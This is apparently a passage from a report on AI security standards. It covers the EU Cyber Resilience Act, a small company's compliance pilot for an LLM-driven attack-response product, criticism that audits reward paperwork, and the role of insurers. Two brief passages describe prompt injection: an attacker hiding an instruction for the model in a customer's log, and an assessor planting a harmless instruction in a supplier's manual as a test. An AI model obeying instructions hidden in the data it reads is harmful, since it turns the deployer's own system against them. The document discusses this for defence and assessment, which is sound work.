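*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys that indirectly indicate how well companies manage AI risks. In one, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But in the other, only one in five businesses reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

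Trout and colleagues see a serious disconnect between the two figures. The gap may be smaller than it looks because the questions differed. A company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without having a mature system for agents, especially if it uses no agents. Neither figure measures how many companies follow a security standard.

Such a count would be useful, but asking companies which standards they follow would not be enough, because some of the ISO 27001 holders in the Cyber Essentials survey lacked basic measures. A survey on EN 304 223 could include questions about when someone last read the assistant's logs, which permissions the assistant has and when the company last tested its incident plan. The answers would still be self-reported, but managers would find it harder to give overly optimistic ones.

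### A security company prepares for an EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices, including many products with no AI in them. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 2026, and most of the other duties start in December 2027.

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a small Cypriot company, prepared one of its products for the Act. The product, SEUXDR, monitors customers' computers for attacks. A language model reads the alerts and chooses a response. If the response is on an approved list, software on the customer's computer carries it out.

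Six engineers began the pilot in October 2025. The first European standard supporting the Act appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, so they had to work largely from the law and general security frameworks. They decided what belonged to the product, registered its parts, and ran five scanning tools to produce evidence. Then they linked the product's risks, measures and policies to the Act's requirements, listed what was missing, and assembled a file for auditors. The resulting map had 1,775 links.

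Most of the gaps they found were in documentation. The company had a measure in place but had not approved the policy, filed the evidence or written down the deadline. Koutidis and colleagues consider this the usual failing of security companies with good engineers and weak compliance procedures. They also give examples of the gaps, by area:

| Area | What the product had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
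| Access | Role-based permissions, session controls | A written procedure; stronger protection of administrator access |
| Encryption | Encrypted and authenticated connections | An approved policy; standard settings for each release |
| Vulnerabilities | Self-updating software, a patching process | A formal response process with deadlines; routine lists of software components |
| Logging | Audit logs, real-time alerts | Fields for the reports the law requires; a plan for how long to keep logs |
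| Suppliers | Outside software packages and a language model | A list of suppliers; a schedule for checking components |
| Development | Input checks, rate limits, automated builds | A checklist; sign-off on security tests; conditions a release has to meet |

Some of these are more than missing documents. Protecting administrator access is a security measure. A condition that stops an untested version from reaching customers changes what the company does, and with a list of suppliers, the company knows whom to call when a component turns out to be compromised. Missing paperwork and missing security are therefore harder to separate than the finding suggests.

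The records on the AI component show the opposite problem. The team registered unpredictable AI behaviour as a critical risk, linked it to a measure called "internal controls" with the status "implemented", and linked that measure to an approved risk management policy. An assessor could follow this complete chain of records and still not know how often the model chooses a harmful response. The company did have other evidence, including tests of a switch for turning the AI off.

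Koutidis and colleagues say the most consequential decision was where to draw the boundary of the product. They left out the customers' log sources, operating systems and infrastructure. That is reasonable for a manufacturer that doesn't control them, but an attacker who can write to a customer's log could try to hide an instruction there for the language model. The team did list prompt manipulation as a threat. An assessor of an AI system should check that threats like this one are still covered when their source is outside the product boundary.

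The case is relevant to AI standards because EN 304 223 requires similar evidence, such as inventories, test records and a process for handling vulnerabilities. It suggests that even a capable security company would have a lot to document before an assessor could pass it. Missing documents may not be the main problem elsewhere, however. A retailer that has just connected a chatbot to its payment system could easily lack the security measures as well as the documents.

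The evidence also comes from Clone Systems itself, which employs several of the researchers and hosts the code of the compliance platform they used. The team judged its own measures, and because the pilot did not aim to declare conformity, it did not test whether an outside assessor would have agreed with the team's judgment. Its planned outputs were documents and plans, and did not include a comparison of how well the product resisted attacks before and after the pilot.

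### The charge that audits reward paperwork

If most of a company's gaps are missing documents, it can get much closer to passing an audit without becoming any harder to attack. For example, approving a policy that describes what engineers already do may change the audit result but not the company's security. Writing the policy also takes engineers' time, and a competitor with worse security may pass first because its documentation is better.

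Some documents are worth writing because someone will use them in an emergency. When OpenAI had to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, a page that named the person responsible for reporting and explained how to find the right contact might have saved weeks.

A more general reply is that security can be judged only by observing how an organisation works. No test can prove that an AI system will resist every attack, and a result for this month's model may not hold for next month's. But an assessor can find out whether the organisation looks for weaknesses, fixes what it finds and notices when something goes wrong. These habits should carry over to new models and new attacks.

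This is right about the limits of testing, but it supports observing a process as well as reading a description of it. With the agreement of the retailer's management, an assessor could hide a harmless instruction in a supplier's manual. If the data custodian's checks stop the file, they work at least against that attack. If not, the assessor can see whether the assistant obeys, how long staff take to notice, and whether they know how to switch refunds off. This exercise tests the data checks, the logs and the incident plan together, and a written policy alone is not enough to pass it.

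Exercises like this need skilled assessors and cost more than reviewing documents. A cheaper substitute is to favor records that staff produce in their normal work. For example, a year of alerts showing when staff dealt with each one is more informative than a monitoring policy and much harder to fake.

### Whether insurers would demand something better

An insurer loses money when a client is attacked, so it has a reason to care whether a standard works, while an auditor is paid either way. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and perhaps to refuse cover to customers that have passed none. They also want auditors to be accredited. Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

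Suppose, with invented figures, that conforming to a standard cuts the retailer's expected claims from €8,000 to €5,000 a year. The insurer could take up to €3,000 off the premium without losing money, so a €2,000 audit could pay for itself. If the standard reduced claims by only €500, no sensible discount would cover the audit. Insurers would in time stop giving discounts for standards that only produced paperwork, and companies would stop following those standards.

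This depends on insurers being able to tell which standards work, and at present they mostly can't. Trout and colleagues report that most AI risk falls under existing policies that don't mention it, so insurers don't price it separately and have no AI premium to discount. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses, which protects the insurer but doesn't improve the customer's security. Claims data also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents would be handling tasks about 500 times as long by the time an insurer had collected three years of claims.

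They therefore suggest basing prices partly on direct tests of the systems. That would reward actual resistance to attack, but it would again require predicting losses from laboratory results, which is difficult.

Insurers also care only about the losses they have to pay for. For a hospital's chatbot, that means the hospital's liability, not all the harm its patients suffer. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one of those models could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders at once, including those that had followed every provision they could.

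Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which would benefit if more companies bought cover and more insurers relied on standards. The many co-authors include people from other insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Trout has endorsed every claim.

Insurers could be very useful to researchers even if they never improve any standards. Trout and colleagues want them to put their incident data in a shared database. Unlike public incident lists, insurers' files include customers that had no incidents. Insurers could also use application forms to ask which standards each customer follows and who checked their compliance. With enough answers, researchers could compare claim rates between companies that follow EN 304 223 and similar ones that don't.
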